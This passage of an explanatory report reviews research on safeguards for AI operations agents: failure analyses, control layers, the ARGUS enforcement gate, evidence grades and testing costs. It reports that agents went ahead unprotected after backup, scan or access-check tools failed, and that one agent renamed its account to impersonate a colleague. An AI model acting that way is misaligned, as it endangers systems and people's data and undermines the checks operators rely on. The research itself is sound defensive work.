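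A problem was flagged in 29 runs, most often by the agent that had made the error or by the coordinating agent. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, though four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the agents got stuck again in a different way.

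Restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had spread to the agents' shared state.

A checkpoint can't detect when an agent needs it, so even the 35 depend on something else detecting the error in time. Wang and colleagues listed the controls that would have both detected the fault and reached it, and checkpoints met both conditions in only one run.

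The paper also describes a case outside the 95 runs, in which an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state might have led it to ask the right person, but would not have changed the account's name back.

An independent judge, given the evidence that the agents ignored, would have caught 70 of the 95 failures and missed 25. A task contract, meaning a fixed statement of the goal and the permitted actions, would have caught 64 and missed 31. If those misses were independent, both safeguards would have missed about eight of the same runs, but the totals are consistent with any number from 0 to 25. The annotations for each run could narrow this range.

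The study has serious limits. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and no human annotated a sample for comparison. In the larger collection, Claude's choice of the original error was within one step of the existing human label in 59% of runs. The tasks were mostly web research questions, with some programming, and none changed a shared system. Claude also judged whether a control would have worked, and nobody reran the agents with the control in place.

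The sample contains only failed runs, which weakens two of the findings. The study records errors whose effects lasted until the run failed, so it was almost certain to find that no response had removed them. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the original error later than the human label did, the agents had repaired the earlier error and failed because of another. Successful runs may also contain many ignored warnings, so the 72% figure shows that evidence was often available, but not that a check acting on it would raise few false alarms.

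### How safeguards get in each other's way

One of the study's findings doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 failed runs by one system and found that 26 (45%) had ended when a model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The filter is a safeguard, but it stopped the agent that was tracking the group's progress. The people who labelled the failures blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs.

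The safeguards around a repair can interfere with one another in similar ways, and testing each one by itself would not reveal these problems. The usual sequence takes the snapshot after re-validation. Copying 100 GB from the nearly full disk takes 17 minutes, so the confirmation that no pod is using the volume is 17 minutes old when the copy is ready. The lease on a worker's claim can expire while the worker waits for a person's approval, and a second worker then starts on the same fault. A rollback changes the resource's version, which may cause the version check to block the next repair.

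Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested whether AI agents carry on without a safeguard when it fails. They gave seven models 12 tasks that required the agent to copy a file before editing it, scan a file before uploading it, or confirm access rights before querying a database. When the team made the protective tool fail, the agent saw the failure and went ahead unprotected in 41 of 249 runs. When they introduced faults at random points instead, this happened in nine of 247 runs. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 cases, so checking only the final result would have missed the problem.

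DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs with a failing tool. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a failure, but only because it skipped the protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs. Even without a fault, a third of all runs lacked the required protection.

Clearer error messages made little difference in a second experiment. Agents dropped the protection about equally often whether the tool reported a failure, an incomplete result or an unknown result. In 68 runs, they went ahead even after a tool had used digitally signed evidence to confirm that the protection was not in place.

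During a repair, an agent may go ahead with a deletion even though the snapshot it depended on has failed. Suppose the snapshot fails because the disk is full, and the agent's goal is to free space. Deleting the volume without a copy would still achieve that goal, so the full disk both prevents the snapshot and gives the agent a reason to skip it.

### Requirements that outlast the plan

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, keeps the safety requirements outside the agent's plan and attaches them to the effects of the agent's actions. For example, before any upload, ordinary code requires proof that the exact file was scanned successfully, whichever tool the agent uses. If the agent edits the file after the scan, the proof no longer counts. The agent may suggest another route. ARGUS tries it on an isolated copy, then checks the requirements again just before each real step.

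The team tested ARGUS in 864 runs with four models. There were 97 unprotected actions in the 288 runs without enforcement and none in the 576 runs with it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly built gate should produce this result. How often agents could still finish their work is more informative. When the protective tool failed and ARGUS only blocked unprotected actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also explained which requirement was missing and how to meet it, the model completed 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

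Most of that gain probably came from the guidance. ARGUS accepted only 23 alternative plans in the whole experiment, and the agents carried out 21 of them, so the isolated trials can't have contributed much to it.

In a separate test of 112 scripted cases, the permission for an action expired, changed or became impossible to confirm after ARGUS had approved the plan. The original version allowed all of these actions, while a version that looked up the current permission before each step rejected them all.

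ARGUS protects only operations that pass through its gate, so an agent with a stray credential could bypass it. Most of the models tested were also small or are now older, so current ones may drop protections less often. Enforcing the requirement in code rather than in the agent's plan is still sensible for any model, because the code that deletes a volume can block the deletion until a snapshot is complete, whatever the agent has decided.

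### Incidents and vendors' claims

Incident reports are the best source on causes of failure that nobody thought to test for. Few designers would have tested for several kinds of backup being useless at once, as happened at GitLab. But incident reports describe only the bad actions that got past every layer, so outsiders don't learn how many were stopped. The operator's own audit records can also reveal the near misses.

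Vendors have the production data that researchers lack, but they seldom publish comparisons. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence about operations tools on a scale that helps separate use from benefit:

| Grade | Evidence | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E0 | A design or proposal | That the idea is feasible on paper |
| E1 | Tests on prepared data or injected faults | How methods compare on those tests |
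| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed | Performance on realistic cases, with hindsight |
| E3 | Deployment or a user study | That people use the tool |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether outcomes improve and what harm occurs |

Google's report that its repair agent has handled thousands of incidents would count as E3. Of the two systems in the survey that could make changes, one had been evaluated in a user study and the other on interactive simulations. Zhao and colleagues apply each grade only to the component that was tested, so years of reliable snapshots in production would not be evidence that a new verifier used with them works.

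Odmark and colleagues go further and call claims about autonomous operations agents "largely unfalsifiable". They argue that published results rarely include a comparison with the agent switched off, a decision rule written in advance, or a large enough sample. They name three open-source tools, K8sGPT, HolmesGPT and Robusta, as useful products without such tests. Their own work supplies the best support for the criticism, because it contained three errors that could each have led to a false result:

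- A faulty database index sometimes returned almost no past incidents when dozens matched. The team noticed because runs that should have been identical gave different results.
- An early analysis found that the agent did 19% better when it could retrieve records of similar incidents. But similar records existed mainly for problems that it had already solved, so those cases were easier. A controlled test reduced the gain to 3.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.
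- Estimates from three runs overstated effects about threefold. One apparent gain of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.003 with 40 runs.

The second error is easy to repeat when evaluating safeguards. If a team sends only its riskiest repairs to a person for approval, the approved repairs will probably fail more often than the automatic ones, even if approval prevents much harm. To measure the benefit, the team would have to randomly assign similar repairs to human approval or automatic execution, at least on a test system.

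"Largely unfalsifiable" is a judgement rather than the result of a count. It overstates the problem with the repair benchmarks, which inject known faults and check the outcome. It describes the evidence on safeguards more accurately, because SREGym and Incident-Arena compare agents with each other, but neither compares the same agent with and without its safeguards.

### The cost of testing and running the layers

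Proper tests are affordable. Odmark and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs for each condition and 40 for small effects. A batch of 60 runs took them about five hours and cost $30 to $60 in model fees. At that rate, the 3,000 trials needed to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 bad actions get through would take about ten days on one cluster and cost $1,500 to $3,000. Testing combinations adds to this, although combinations with fewer layers need fewer trials because they let more actions through. Engineers' time would probably cost more than the model fees, because someone has to write the bad actions, and repeating 20 actions 150 times would not test 3,000 different ones.

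Once the layers are in use, the time and effort each one takes depend mainly on whether it involves a person. Checks in ordinary code usually take milliseconds. GuardedAct's simulation added about eight seconds, which is short compared with most outages. Blocking an action takes little computation, but people then have to finish what the agent could not. In the ARGUS test with blocking alone, GPT-4o mini left 26 of 35 tasks undone.

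Suppose a system sends 35 of every 100 repairs to an engineer, the same share as GuardedAct, and each approval takes ten minutes. That adds 350 minutes of delay. If the engineer stops five bad repairs, approval saves time overall only if they would have caused more than 70 minutes of extra outage each, on average. Deleting a production database would cause more than that, but a needless restart would not. If 35 interruptions make the engineer less careful and she stops only two bad repairs, the average would have to be almost three hours.
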